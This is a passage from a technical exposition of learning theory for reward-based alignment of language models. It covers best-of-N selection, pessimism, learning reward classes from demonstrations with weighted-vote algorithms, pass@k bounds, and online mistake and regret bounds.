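Every binary reward therefore fails on at least 1/2 − 1/(4p) of these slates on average, which is 37.5% for five responses and 49.5% for 101. Hanneke, Wang and Xu state a bound of 1/2 for the share of sampled responses that a binary reward misjudges, but the exact minimum is also 1/2 − 1/(4p). A learned reward reaches this minimum by accepting the one-sentence summary and rejecting the longest one. The difference vanishes as p grows and doesn't affect their conclusion.

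Random tie-breaking is essential here too. If the learned reward accepts every summary on new prompts and ties go to the shortest, best-of-N always picks the shortest candidate. This succeeds only because the tie-breaking rule already contains the right order, which the binary reward cannot express.

With a real-valued score that decreases in j, such as −j, best-of-N returns the shortest candidate and solves the problem. The failure therefore comes from restricting the learned reward to two values, not from learning a reward before seeing the candidates.

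The score does not have to be close to the true reward. With 101 possible lengths, the score 1 − j/102 has a mean squared error of about 0.33 on the reference policy's responses, averaged over the cutoffs. A constant score of 1/2 has a smaller error, 0.25, but best-of-N with random tie-breaking then fails half the time. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often the learned and true rewards order two sampled responses differently, counting a pair as half an error when only one of the rewards ties the responses. By this measure, the decreasing score has error 0 and the constant score has error 0.25. They prove that when this error is small, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal for the *win rate*, the chance of beating a fresh sample from the reference policy, with ties counting half.

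### Pessimism and the exceptional prompt

*Pessimism* means judging each response by a low estimate of its reward, so that the learner avoids responses whose quality is uncertain from the data. For binary rewards, one can define it using the *version space*, the set of reward functions in R that agree with every training label. Hanneke, Wang and Xu also remove from this set any function that rejects every candidate in the test slate, since a large enough slate almost certainly contains a good response. The pessimistic rule then accepts a candidate only if every remaining function accepts it.

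The rule solves the summary problem. If the shortest candidate has three sentences, every surviving function has a cutoff of at least 3 and accepts it. One of these functions has a cutoff of exactly 3 and rejects everything longer, so the rule accepts only the three-sentence summary. On the class with one always-good response, the rule accepts response 1 whenever the slate contains it.

Pessimism also has a strong guarantee in classical binary classification, where it corresponds to the *Closure algorithm*. This algorithm returns the smallest member of the class that contains all the positive examples, such as the smallest rectangle around a set of points. According to *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025), the algorithm needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples for a class of VC dimension d, which is optimal. The class has to be *intersection-closed*, meaning that the overlap of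 any members is also a member, as with rectangles. Reward classes often lack this property. If one function accepts only response 1 to a prompt and another accepts only response 2, their overlap accepts nothing.

The third class produces this conflict. Each prompt has two responses, and one prompt is exceptional, but the learner doesn't know which. For example, response 1 could use a function's usual name, which works in every programming language except possibly one.

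| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 (exceptional) | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |
| Response 2 | 0 or 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

The alignment dimension is 1. On any single prompt, either response can be the only good one, depending on whether the prompt is exceptional. Response 1 cannot be bad on two prompts, because only one of them can be exceptional.

Suppose that response 2 is bad on every ordinary prompt and the training data do not include the exceptional one. The slate for a new prompt contains both responses. Under some surviving functions the new prompt is ordinary and only response 1 is good, while under others it is the exceptional prompt and only response 2 is good. No response is good under all of them, so the pessimistic rule accepts neither. If the reference policy generates both equally often and best-of-N breaks the tie at random, best-of-N chooses the bad response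 on half of the new ordinary prompts.

The failure lasts only while any new prompt could be the exceptional one. Once a training label shows that response 1 is bad on some prompt, that prompt must be the exceptional one, and the rule accepts response 1 on all others. If the exceptional prompt made up 1% of the distribution, 500 training slates of six would reveal it with probability above 99%. With 100,000 equally likely prompts, 1,000 slates would usually miss it. If both responses are good on the exceptional prompt, no label can identify it, because an ordinary prompt can have the same rewards.

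### A default with corrections

A simple binary reward works for this class. It gives response 1 the higher value and response 2 the lower one, and swaps them on any prompt where a training label shows that response 1 is bad. Best-of-N then picks a bad response only if all N candidates are bad, or if response 1 is bad on the test prompt and no training label has shown this.

Let q be the probability that a random slate reveals the exception, meaning that it comes from the exceptional prompt and shows response 1 to be bad. If no training slate reveals the exception, the default adds at most q to the test error. The added error can exceed ε only if q is above ε and none of the m training slates reveals the exception, which has probability at most (1 − ε)^m. So ln(1/δ)/ε slates are enough, apart from the error due to slates with no good response.

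The one-inclusion graph leads to the same default. On n prompts where exactly one response is good, the comparator prefers response 1 on all of them or on all but one. The graph is therefore a star, with the pattern "response 1 everywhere" at its centre and the n single-exception patterns around it. Pointing every edge towards the centre gives the default rule, and at most one edge leaves each pattern. Pointing every edge outwards would make the learner predict an exception on every hidden prompt. Hanneke, Wang and Xu turned to the one-inclusion graph after concluding from the failures of ERM and pessimism that it matters how a learner resolves ties at the test prompt.

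In practice, pessimism is usually less strict than taking the lowest reward in the version space. Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty λα(x, y) from the learned reward, where α measures how unusual a response is. They train a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical responses, then use its squared error on each new response as α. Best-of-N picks the response with the highest adjusted score, so it always has a candidate to return. On the class with an exceptional prompt, penalizing both responses equally would leave them in the same order as under the default reward.

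In the school mathematics experiment, the penalty raised accuracy at N = 512 from 71.5% to 81.1%. On a set of hard reasoning tasks unlike the network's training data, accuracy at N = 512 was 1.7% with the reward model alone, 11.0% with the penalised reward and 22.1% with the penalty alone. The reward model was evidently unreliable on these tasks, and avoiding unusual responses worked better than following it.

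### When a learned score is enough

Hanneke, Wang and Xu leave open whether learn-then-optimise works in general with real-valued scores. It works for every reward class of alignment dimension 0, at least for text. In such a class, for any two responses to a prompt, at least one is good whenever the other is. Ranking that response at least as high as the other gives a consistent order of all responses to the prompt, so the highest-ranked candidate in a slate is good if any candidate is. Numerical scores can represent this order because there are only countably many finite texts, and the learner needs no training data. Pessimism also succeeds on these classes because the sets of good candidates are nested, and the smallest non-empty one contains only responses that are good under every surviving function.

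When each prompt has only two responses, learn-then-optimise also works for every learnable class. The learner can train a comparator, then score the response the comparator prefers as 1 and the other as 0.

For text, the open cases therefore have at least three responses per prompt and an alignment dimension of at least 1. The tournament still works when equally good responses form a cycle, because a response's points depend on the other candidates in the slate. A learned score cannot reproduce a cycle, and it must rank responses before the learner sees the slate.

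## Finite reward classes and one demonstrated response

The tournament learns from labelled slates, which contain both good and bad responses, whereas a demonstration contains only one good response to a training prompt. In October 2025 Joshi and colleagues proved that every finite reward class R is learnable from a number of demonstrations that grows only logarithmically with |R|.

The training data consist of m prompts from an unknown distribution D, each with a response from a *demonstrator*, which can be one expert, a crowd or another model. The *value* of a policy is its average true reward on fresh prompts, which for binary rewards is the share of its responses that are good. *Learnable from demonstrations* has the same meaning as for other kinds of data, except that the learner's value only has to come within ε of the demonstrator's. A demonstrator is *optimal* if each of its responses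 has the highest possible reward for its prompt.

### A small reward class or a small class of demonstrators

Theories of imitation learning often assume that the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small known class Π. If the demonstrator writes programs, Π has to describe which working programs it prefers, how often it switches between them, and what it names its variables, whereas a reward class only has to describe which programs work.

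A small reward class doesn't imply a small class of demonstrators, because even one reward function can have many optimal demonstrators. Suppose there are 100 prompts with three good responses each. For each prompt, a demonstrator could choose with equal probability among any non-empty subset of the three. That gives seven options per prompt and 7^100, or about 3 × 10^84, possible demonstrators. If the probabilities can be unequal, there are infinitely many.

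In the other direction, a small class of demonstrators does give a small reward class. For each policy π in Π, let r_π accept exactly the responses that π produces with positive probability. This gives at most |Π| reward functions. If the demonstrator π̃ is optimal, every response that r_π̃ accepts has the highest true reward. For rewards between 0 and 1, a learner that gives responses accepted by r_π̃ on all but a fraction ε of prompts therefore loses at most ε in true value. This holds even if the true reward is not one of the functions r_π.

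For optimal demonstrators, then, any guarantee for small reward classes also covers small classes of demonstrators, but the converse does not hold. The argument fails for a demonstrator who makes mistakes, because r_π̃ accepts the mistakes too. In practice, a developer who fine-tunes a language model already has a class of policies (the model with all possible settings of its weights) but no ready-made reward class. Joshi and colleagues do not settle which reward class to use.

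### Where maximum likelihood fails

*Maximum likelihood* picks the policy in a class Π that gives the demonstrated responses the highest joint probability. Supervised fine-tuning does this when it minimises log-loss on prompts and responses. If Π is finite and contains an optimal demonstrator, the chosen policy's value is within 6 ln(2|Π|/δ)/m of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof shows that the policy *clones* the demonstrator, meaning that it gives each response almost the same probability as the demonstrator does.

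Cloning the demonstrator can be impossible even when answering correctly is trivial. Suppose R contains a single reward function, which accepts every response to every prompt. Any answer is correct, so the learner needs no data to answer correctly. But if the demonstrator chooses arbitrarily between two responses on each of 2m prompts, m demonstrations leave at least half of those choices unknown.

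Using maximum likelihood with a reward class R requires converting the rewards into policies. A natural choice is to allow every policy that gives only responses accepted by some function in R. For example, R might contain a strict function that accepts only program A on every prompt and a lenient one that accepts both A and D. The strict function is correct, so the demonstrator always gives A.

Both functions accept every demonstration. Maximising the likelihood requires A on the training prompts, but responses to other prompts don't affect the likelihood, so a policy that gives A on the training prompts and D everywhere else maximises it. With 1,000 demonstrations and 100,000 equally likely prompts, this policy is wrong at least 99% of the time. A policy that gives A everywhere also maximises the likelihood, so the failure depends on an unlucky choice among tied policies, as it did for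 empirical risk minimisation.

Reducing the class to one policy per reward function removes the ties but can make the failure certain. Suppose there is one prompt, and each policy chooses uniformly among the responses its reward function accepts. The false reward function accepts a response y\* and 99 others. The true one accepts y\* and 100 responses that the false one rejects. The demonstrator always gives y\*.

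Each demonstration has probability 1/100 under the false function's policy and 1/101 under the true one's. After 1,000 demonstrations, the false function's likelihood is about 21,000 times as high, and more data widen the gap. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false function's policy, which gives a bad response 99% of the time. The error comes from assuming that demonstrators use all good responses equally often, which favours reward functions that accept fewer responses. Joshi and colleagues show that if no reward function accepts more than κ responses to a prompt, (ln|R| + ln(1/δ))/ε demonstrations ensure that maximum likelihood has at least a 1/κ chance of giving a good response on all but a fraction ε of prompts. For essays or programs, κ is so large that this guarantees almost nothing.

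These examples show that a small reward class is not enough for maximum likelihood to work. Supervised fine-tuning may still work in practice, because a neural network is unlikely to switch from A to D on exactly the prompts it hasn't seen.

### Why a majority vote is slow

In the example with A and D, the learner can answer correctly without knowing which reward function is true, because both accept A. More generally, the learner can keep every reward function that accepts all the demonstrations so far and answer with a response that all the remaining functions accept. If such a response exists, it is good, because the true reward function is never eliminated. If none exists, at least one remaining function rejects whichever response is demonstrated next and is eliminated. The learner therefore makes at most |R| − 1 mistakes on any sequence of prompts.

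For a million reward functions, that bound is 999,999. In ordinary classification, the *halving algorithm* chooses the response that the most surviving functions accept. It makes at most log₂|H| mistakes on a class H, because after each mistake the correct label eliminates at least half of the surviving functions. This argument fails when there are several good responses, because a function that accepts the learner's bad response can also accept the demonstration and survive.

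The following class has 1,001 reward functions, 500 prompts and two responses, A and B.

| | On prompt t | On every other prompt |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | only B is good | only B is good |
| Two other functions for each t | only A is good | A and B are good |

When prompt t first appears, every surviving function except the true one accepts A, and every surviving function except the two for prompt t accepts B. A majority vote therefore picks A, which is wrong. The demonstration B then eliminates only those two functions, and the same thing happens on each new prompt, so the vote makes 500 mistakes in a row. If the prompts are equally likely and the learner has 250 demonstrations, it fails on at least half of test prompts.

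### The weighted vote

Joshi and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to reward functions that reject the learner's own answers. For binary rewards and an optimal demonstrator, the method runs as follows:

1. Give every reward function in R a weight of 1.
2. For each prompt, add up the weights of the functions that accept each response, and answer with the response that has the highest total.
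3. When the demonstration arrives, set the weight of every function that rejects it to 0.
4. Double the weight of every function that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer. Leave all other weights unchanged, and return to step 2.

The learner gets no feedback on whether its own answer was good. In the class of 1,001 functions, it first answers A and then sees B. The weights of two functions drop to 0, and the true reward's weight doubles to 2 because it alone accepts B and rejects A. On the second prompt, A and B both have a total weight of 998. If the learner breaks the tie by choosing A, it makes another mistake and the true reward's weight rises to 4. From then on, B always has the higher total. The weighted vote therefore makes at most two mistakes, while the majority vote makes 500.

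**Theorem** (Joshi and colleagues). If every demonstration is good, the weighted vote makes at most log₂|R| mistakes.

The proof tracks the total weight, which starts at |R| and never increases. Step 3 removes at least the weight of the functions that accept the learner's answer but not the demonstration. Step 4 adds an amount equal to the weight of the functions that accept the demonstration but not the learner's answer. The learner chose the answer with the highest total weight, so the functions that accept its answer weigh at least as much as those that accept the demonstration. This remains true after excluding the functions that accept both, so step 3 removes at least as much as step 4 adds.

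The true reward accepts every demonstration, so its weight never falls, and it doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which cannot exceed the total weight of at most |R|, so M ≤ log₂|R|. For a million reward functions, the learner makes at most 19 mistakes, however long the sequence. The theorem holds for any order of prompts and any choice of good demonstrations, even if the demonstrator picks them in response to the learner's answers.

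### From mistakes to test error

To turn this into a policy for new prompts, the learner goes through the m demonstrations once and saves its policy just before each one. For each test prompt, it picks one of the m saved policies at random and gives that policy's answer.

Version t has not seen prompt t, so its chance of a mistake on that prompt equals its error on a fresh test prompt. The final policy's error, averaged over samples, is therefore the expected number of mistakes divided by m, which is at most log₂|R|/m.

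A short argument gives a bound that holds with high probability. Let L_t be the error of version t, and let M_t be 1 if it makes a mistake on prompt t and 0 otherwise. Given the earlier data, the average of 2^(−M_t) is 1 − L_t/2, which is at most e^(−L_t/2). Multiplying over all m prompts and applying Markov's inequality shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(L₁ + … + L_m)/2 ≤ M ln 2 + ln(1/δ) ≤ ln|R| + ln(1/δ).

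The error of the final policy is the average of the L_t, so it is at most 2 ln(|R|/δ)/m. For |R| = 10⁶, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 337 demonstrations are enough. The bound for empirical risk minimisation in ordinary classification, ln(|H|/δ)/ε, gives 169, so seeing only one of many good responses at most doubles this bound. The bound on the policy's error doesn't depend on the number of possible responses or the number of good ones. Joshi and colleagues prove a bound of the same order with larger constants, which also covers real-valued rewards. No learner can improve on this order for all finite classes, because ordinary classification is the special case with one good response per prompt.

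The method is not practical as it stands. It stores one weight per reward function, and a network with ten 32-bit weights can represent up to 2^320, or about 10^96, functions. With a million such weights, ln|R| can be as high as 22 million, which raises the bound for the same ε and δ to about 440 million demonstrations. For infinite classes the bound is infinite, so a finite bound must use a dimension of the class in place of ln|R|.

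The final policy is also random, and there may be no single function in R under which its answers to different prompts are all good. The rule that looks for a response accepted by all surviving functions can avoid both problems, but its bound grows at least linearly in |R|. Joshi and colleagues ask whether a deterministic policy, or one that fits a single reward function, can achieve the logarithmic rate.

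### Demonstrators who make mistakes

One bad demonstration would permanently set the true reward's weight to 0, so for imperfect demonstrators Joshi and colleagues use a gentler update with a step size s between 0 and 1. For binary rewards, if every function accepts at least one response to each prompt, they multiply a function's weight by 1 + s when it rejects the learner's answer and by 1 − s when it rejects the demonstration. If it rejects both, they apply both factors. For real-valued rewards, the change depends on how far each response falls short of the best one.

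Let Δ be the demonstrator's average shortfall from the best possible reward. If every prompt has a good response and the demonstrator fails on 5% of prompts, Δ is 0.05. With a suitable step size, the learner's value is within ε of the demonstrator's once m is of order

((ln|R| + ln(1/δ))/ε)(1 + Δ/ε).

For an optimal demonstrator the last factor is 1. At ε = 0.01, it is 6 for a demonstrator who fails on 5% of prompts and 51 for one who fails on half. With a suboptimal demonstrator, the number of demonstrations grows like 1/ε² as the learner tries to match the demonstrator more closely. The best step size depends on Δ, so the developer needs an upper bound on Δ. Setting the bound to 1 is always safe, but it gives up the faster 1/ε guarantee if the demonstrator is optimal.

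The idea of reweighting reward functions comes from an older paper, *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007), which treats imitation as a repeated game and applies a multiplicative-weights algorithm to it. The setting is a Markov decision process, in which an agent takes a series of actions and each can change the situation it faces next. The algorithm alternates between finding the best policy for the current weighted mixture of rewards and shifting weight towards the rewards under which that policy does worst compared with the demonstrator.

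Joshi and colleagues learned of this work while writing their own paper. They believe the older proof can be adapted to single responses and would show that every finite reward class is learnable from order (ln|R| + ln(1/δ))/ε² demonstrations. Their paper adds the faster 1/ε rate for optimal demonstrators and a method that goes through the data once, whereas the older method goes back over the whole dataset at each step.

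The weighted mixture serves only to find answers that perform well under every reward function that might be true. Neither method is designed to identify the true reward, which often cannot be determined from demonstrations.

### Returning k responses

Benchmarks for code and mathematics often use pass@k, which counts a prompt as solved if at least one of k responses is good. In the theory of learning from demonstrations, the learner chooses the k responses together and can deliberately make them different. The training data still contain one response per prompt.

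For optimal demonstrators, Joshi and colleagues make two changes to the weighted vote. The learner picks its k responses one at a time, each time choosing the response with the most weight among reward functions that reject all its earlier picks. After seeing the demonstration, the learner again gives weight 0 to every function that rejects the demonstration. If a function accepts the demonstration but rejects all k responses, the learner multiplies its weight by k + 1 instead of 2.

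The larger factor is safe because k varied responses cover so much weight. At each pick, the learner could have chosen the demonstrated response. Its actual choice therefore newly covers at least as much weight as the functions that accept the demonstration and are still uncovered. Some of the newly covered functions may accept the demonstration too. Leaving those out, the rest still weigh at least as much as the demonstration's functions that remain uncovered after the pick. Summing over the k picks gives

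weight accepting some pick but not the demonstration ≥ k × weight accepting the demonstration but no pick.

The update removes the left side and adds the right side, so the total weight still never increases. Each mistake now multiplies the weight of the true reward by k + 1, so Joshi and colleagues obtain a bound of log_{k+1}|R| mistakes. For a million reward functions, the limit falls from 19 mistakes at k = 1 to 4 at k = 16.

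This limit is the best possible in general. Suppose each of n prompts has k + 1 possible responses, exactly one of which is good, and the class has one reward function for each way of choosing the good responses. The class then has (k + 1)^n reward functions. Whichever k responses the learner returns for a prompt, the one it leaves out may be the good one, so it can fail on all n prompts.

### Two responses and a small bias

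Joshi and colleagues left open whether returning k responses also helps when the demonstrator makes mistakes. Chakraborty and Ma (2026) proved in *The Statistical Benefits of Multiple Responses for Learning from Demonstrations* that it helps even more in that case. For arbitrary demonstrators, a learner that returns one response can need order 1/ε² demonstrations, while order 1/ε is enough for any k ≥ 2.

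Their explanation uses one prompt with two responses, a and b, only one of which is good. The demonstrator gives the good one with probability 1/2 + 2ε. A learner that returns one response must be right with probability at least 1/2 + ε, so it has to identify which response the demonstrator prefers. For ε = 0.01, the demonstrator is right 52% of the time, and identifying the preferred response with 95% confidence takes about 1,700 demonstrations. For ε = 0.001, it takes about 170,000.

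A learner that returns both a and b is always right and needs no demonstrations, because it no longer has to estimate a small difference in frequency. In larger problems, such a learner still has to find out which responses might be good, but it doesn't need to rank them precisely.

Part of this advantage comes from the scoring, because Chakraborty and Ma compare the best of the learner's k responses with a single response from the demonstrator. In the example, the learner scores 100% and the demonstrator scores 52%, even though the learner knows nothing that the demonstrator doesn't.

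### An update that tolerates bad demonstrations

The learner of Chakraborty and Ma picks its k responses in the same greedy way but never sets a weight to 0. For binary rewards, it changes the weights as follows:

| Accepts the demonstration | Accepts at least one of the k responses | Weight multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 1 + k/4 |
| No | Yes | 3/4 |
| Yes | Yes | 1 |
| No | No | 1 |

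By the inequality for greedy picks, the functions in the second row weigh at least k times as much as those in the first. The second row loses a quarter of its weight, which is at least as much as the first row gains, so the total weight never exceeds |R|.

Call a prompt a loss if the demonstration is good and all k responses are bad, and a win if the reverse holds. Each loss raises the logarithm of the true reward's weight by ln(1 + k/4), and each win lowers it by ln(4/3). For k ≥ 2, a loss changes it by more than a win does. Since the weight cannot exceed |R|, it follows that

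losses − wins ≤ ln|R| / ln(1 + k/4).

With a million reward functions, the learner is at most 34 prompts behind the demonstrator at k = 2 and at most 8 behind at k = 16, however many prompts they have seen. Because this bound does not grow with the number of prompts m, the average shortfall is at most of order 1/m, which gives the 1/ε rate.

The argument cannot work for k = 1, because the greedy inequality then allows the weight of the first row to grow by at most the fraction that the second row loses. Raising a weight by a quarter and then lowering it by a quarter leaves it lower than before, so a win lowers the logarithm by more than a loss raises it. Over many wins and losses, the learner's losses can therefore exceed its wins by a growing margin without the weight of the true reward reaching |R|.

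To handle real-valued rewards, Chakraborty and Ma replace each reward function with a series of yes/no tests, such as whether the reward is at least 0.1 or at least 0.2. Their update does not require a bound on the demonstrator's mistakes in advance, unlike the gentler update for single responses.

### How many demonstrations are enough

For any demonstrator and any true reward in R, Chakraborty and Ma prove that the learner's pass@k value is within ε of the demonstrator's value, with probability at least 1 − δ, once m reaches

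(3 ln|R|/ln k + 3 ln(1/δ) + 1)/ε.

With |R| = 10⁶, ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and k = 2, the three terms are 59.8, 9.0 and 1. They sum to 69.8, so 698 demonstrations are enough. Raising k to 16 makes ln k four times as large, which reduces the first term to 14.9 and the sum to 24.9, so 250 demonstrations are enough. Further increases in k help less and less because the other two terms stay the same. The bound is 190 at k = 100 and never falls below 100.

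When ε falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the bound for k = 2 rises tenfold, to 6,979. For a single response and an arbitrary demonstrator, the corresponding quantity (ln|R| + ln(1/δ))/ε² rises a hundredfold, from about 1,700 to 168,000, ignoring constants.

Chakraborty and Ma also prove a lower bound of the same form, so the division by ln k is the best possible in general. In their construction, every prompt has 2k candidate responses and only one is good. On a prompt missing from the training data, a learner that returns k responses includes the good one at most half the time. This holds even for an optimal demonstrator, so once the learner returns two or more responses, the demonstrator's mistakes don't change the order of the worst-case bound. The upper bound's constant is 384 times the lower bound's, so the figures of 698 and 250 are sufficient, but the true requirement may be much smaller.

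The guarantee also depends on choosing the k responses together. Developers usually draw k independent samples from one policy, and the best rates for that case are still unknown.

### One policy for every reward

The bound above applies to one true reward, fixed before anyone collects the data. With probability at most δ, the sample produces a policy that falls more than ε short of the demonstrator under that reward, but the samples that do this can differ from one reward to another. A stronger requirement is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, one policy comes within ε of the demonstrator under every reward function in R at once. This would matter if several reward functions plausibly described what people want and the model had to satisfy all of them.

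The same learner meets this requirement. Applying the earlier bound to each reward function with failure probability δ/|R| and adding up the probabilities replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(|R|/δ). For |R| = 10⁶, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the sufficient numbers are:

| k | One fixed reward | Every reward in R |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 698 | 1,113 |
| 4 | 399 | 814 |
| 16 | 250 | 664 |
| 100 | 190 | 605 |

The last column contains the term 3 ln|R|/ε, which doesn't shrink as k grows. Chakraborty and Ma show that, for small ε, no learner can avoid a term of this order.

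The proof arranges prompts in blocks of k. For k = 16, each prompt has 32 candidate responses. In each block, a reward function accepts only one candidate on one prompt and all 32 on each of the other 15. The demonstrator gives one arbitrary candidate on each prompt.

Suppose each prompt has probability p. Under one fixed reward, only one prompt per block matters, and after 1/p demonstrations there is about a 37% chance that the learner has not seen it. When the policy has to do well for every reward, all 16 prompts matter, because for each prompt some reward function accepts only the demonstrated response. After 1/p demonstrations, the learner has still not seen about six of the 16. Reducing the expected number of unseen prompts to one takes ln(16)/p demonstrations, or 2.8 times as many. This extra factor of ln k, with k = 16 here, cancels the division by ln k.

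The construction needs k rare prompts in every block, so it works only when ε is small compared with 1/k. Formally, ε must be at most 1/(384k), which is about 0.00016 for k = 16, and must also be small compared with the demonstrator's shortfall. At ε = 0.1, the best dependence on k is unknown, but the improvement from 1/ε² to 1/ε still holds under the stronger requirement.

If the demonstrator is optimal under every reward function in R, the learner needs no demonstrations. For almost every prompt, some response is then best under all of these functions. The learner knows the functions, so it can find such a response by maximising their sum.

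### Which of the k responses is good

A good pass@k score means that at least one of the k responses is good, but a user who needs one answer still has to choose among them. A checker can make that choice for a formal proof or a program with a reliable test suite. There may be no reliable checker for an essay or medical advice. Chakraborty and Ma leave the effect of an imperfect checker as an open problem.

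In the example with responses a and b, returning both still leaves the difficult part, which is choosing between them. A user who picks one at random is right half the time, which is worse than the demonstrator's 52%. Choosing from demonstrations alone again requires detecting a small bias, which takes 1,700 demonstrations at ε = 0.01. Labelled data like the tournament's would be far more efficient, since one correct label on either response shows which is good.

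## Prompts that arrive in sequence

The weighted vote's bound of log₂|R| mistakes holds for any order of prompts, but only for finite reward classes. The theory of *online learning* extends such guarantees to infinite classes. In each of T rounds, an adversary picks a prompt, the learner answers, and the adversary gives feedback. The adversary can adapt each prompt to the learner's earlier answers. In the realizable setting, all the feedback must fit a single reward function in R, and the learner tries to minimize mistakes.

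### Mistake trees

In binary classification, the *Littlestone dimension* is the number of mistakes that the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case. Take the running-time cutoffs again, with programs that run for 1, 2 or 3 seconds. The adversary asks about 2 seconds first and chooses the next input according to the label it announces:

| First input | Label | Second input | Label | Cutoff that fits |
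|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0 | 1 second | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 seconds | 0 | 1 second | 1 | 1.5 |
| 2 seconds | 1 | 3 seconds | 0 | 2.5 |
| 2 seconds | 1 | 3 seconds | 1 | 3.5 |

In both rounds, the adversary can announce the opposite of whatever label the learner predicts, and some cutoff will still fit both announced labels. The adversary can therefore force two mistakes.

A *mistake tree* of depth d has an input at each node, a branch below it for each of the two labels, and d inputs on every path from top to bottom. A class shatters the tree if, for every path, some function in the class gives all the labels along it. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree that the class shatters, or infinity if it shatters trees of every depth. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) explains that the tree describes an adversary's strategy, in which each pair of branches lets the adversary cause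 a mistake whatever the learner predicts.

Nick Littlestone's *Standard Optimal Algorithm* makes at most d mistakes, where d is this dimension. For each new input, it splits the surviving functions by label and predicts the label whose group has the larger dimension. The two groups cannot both have dimension d, because joining their trees under the new input would give a shattered tree of depth d + 1, so after a mistake the surviving functions have dimension at most d − 1.

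For n cutoffs, the Littlestone dimension is log₂ n rounded down, so binary search is optimal and makes at most 19 mistakes on a million cutoffs. Daga and Ramu (2026), in *How many mistakes does it take to learn an interval?*, calculate the exact dimension for intervals. Apart from very small cases, doubling the number of points adds two mistakes, one for each endpoint. The Littlestone dimension is never smaller than the VC dimension, because a shattered set of inputs becomes a shattered tree if each level uses a different input.

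### A tree for each kind of feedback

When a prompt has several good responses, the number of mistakes also depends on what the adversary reveals. Pour and colleagues study three kinds of feedback, which the learner receives after answering. Their trees have one branch for each response the learner could give, labeled with the adversary's feedback. For every path through the tree, some reward function in R must meet the condition in the table.

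| Feedback | Condition on the reward function | Dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Full set of good responses | Its good responses are exactly the revealed sets, and it rejects all the learner's answers | L_set |
| Demonstration, and whether the learner erred | It accepts every demonstration and rejects all the learner's answers | L_known |
| Demonstration only | It accepts every demonstration and rejects at least d of the learner's answers | L_unknown |

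For the first two kinds of feedback, the dimension is the depth of the deepest shattered tree. For demonstrations alone, the dimension is the largest possible d, and the tree may be deeper than d. Since the learner never finds out which answers were wrong, the adversary can wait until the end of the path to decide.

**Theorem** (Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David). For each kind of feedback, the number of mistakes the best deterministic learner makes in the worst case equals the smaller of the corresponding dimension and T.

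More feedback cannot hurt, so L_set ≤ L_known ≤ L_unknown. For a finite class, all three are at most log₂|R|. All three are zero exactly when every prompt has a response that all the functions in R accept.

A learner can make many more mistakes when it sees only demonstrations than when it sees the full set of good responses. Suppose there are 20 prompts, and exactly one of responses A and B is good on each, in an unknown pattern. Every prompt also has 2^20 extra responses, each of which spells out one possible pattern and is good only if that pattern is correct. The full set for the first prompt reveals the pattern, so L_set is 1. An adversary that demonstrates only A or B can force a mistake on every prompt, so L_known is 20.

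With demonstrations alone, the learner cannot tell when it has made a mistake, so the proof for the Standard Optimal Algorithm no longer works. Pour and colleagues have the learner count, for each surviving reward function, the mistakes it has made so far if that function is the true one. The learner then chooses the answer that minimises the worst final count the adversary can still force. The weighted vote uses the same count, stored as a power of two.

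### When no reward function fits

In the agnostic setting, the set of good responses can change arbitrarily from round to round and need not match any function in R. *Regret* is the learner's expected number of mistakes minus the number of rounds on which the best function in R has the wrong set of good responses.

Pour and colleagues give a class with one prompt, three responses and three reward functions, each of which rejects a different response. In the realizable setting, the learner makes at most one mistake, because it can repeat the first demonstration. In the agnostic setting with demonstrations alone, its regret can be at least T/9.

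To force this regret, the adversary demonstrates a uniformly random response in each round, so the demonstrations carry no information. Let response 1 be the one that the learner gives most often, in at least a third of rounds on average. When the demonstration is 1, only response 1 is good. Otherwise, only responses 2 and 3 are good. Response 1 is bad two thirds of the time, and each of the others is bad one third of the time. Over 900 rounds, the learner makes at least 400 mistakes on average, while the function whose set of good responses is always 2 and 3 is wrong in about 300.

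The earlier bound for demonstrators who make mistakes doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the true reward lies in R.

With full sets, the regret on the same class is at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, however long the sequence is. The learner picks each response with probability proportional to the total weight of the functions that accept it. After a mistake, it doubles the weight of every function whose set was exactly right, and after a good response, it halves the weight of every function whose set was wrong. The base-2 logarithm of a function's weight is then the number of mistakes the learner has made minus the number that function has made. The total weight starts at 3 and never rises on average, which gives the bound.

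Constant regret is possible because the benchmark is strict. A reward function counts as wrong if its set differs from the true one by even a single response, while the learner needs only one good response. A more lenient benchmark would count a function as right whenever every response it accepts is good. Pour and colleagues show that demonstrations could then be useless. Suppose there are two functions, one accepting only response 1 and the other only response 2, and one of these responses is always good. The adversary always demonstrates a random other good response, so the learner never finds out which of the two is good.

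For general classes, Pour and colleagues prove these upper bounds on regret:

- With full sets, it is at most of order √(L_set T log T).
- With a demonstration and a report of whether the learner erred, it is at most of order √(L_known |Y| T log T), where |Y| is the number of possible responses.

The proof of the second bound uses many copies of the optimal realizable learner, each trained on a different small subset of the rounds. On the rounds where the best reward function is right, one copy makes at most L_known mistakes. A bandit algorithm competes with this copy, using only feedback on whether the response it gave was good. The factor |Y| makes the bound useless for text, because with a billion possible responses the bound exceeds the number of rounds, T, until T is more than a billion.

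### Random answers

The theorem for the three dimensions assumes a deterministic learner and finitely many responses. *Online Learning with Set-valued Feedback* (Raman, Subedi and Tewari, 2023) shows that learning can require randomness when there are infinitely many responses. Its setting is full-set feedback for functions that each give a single response per prompt, and a sequence is realizable if one of these functions gives a good response to every prompt in it.

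In one example, responses are natural numbers, exactly one number is bad in each round, and each function always gives the same number. The adversary can make any deterministic learner wrong in every round by declaring its answer bad. After T rounds, some number has never been bad, so the sequence is realizable. But a learner that picks uniformly at random from 1 to T is wrong with probability at most 1/T in each round, so on average it is wrong at most once over all T rounds. This works because the adversary knows the learner's probabilities but not the number it will draw.

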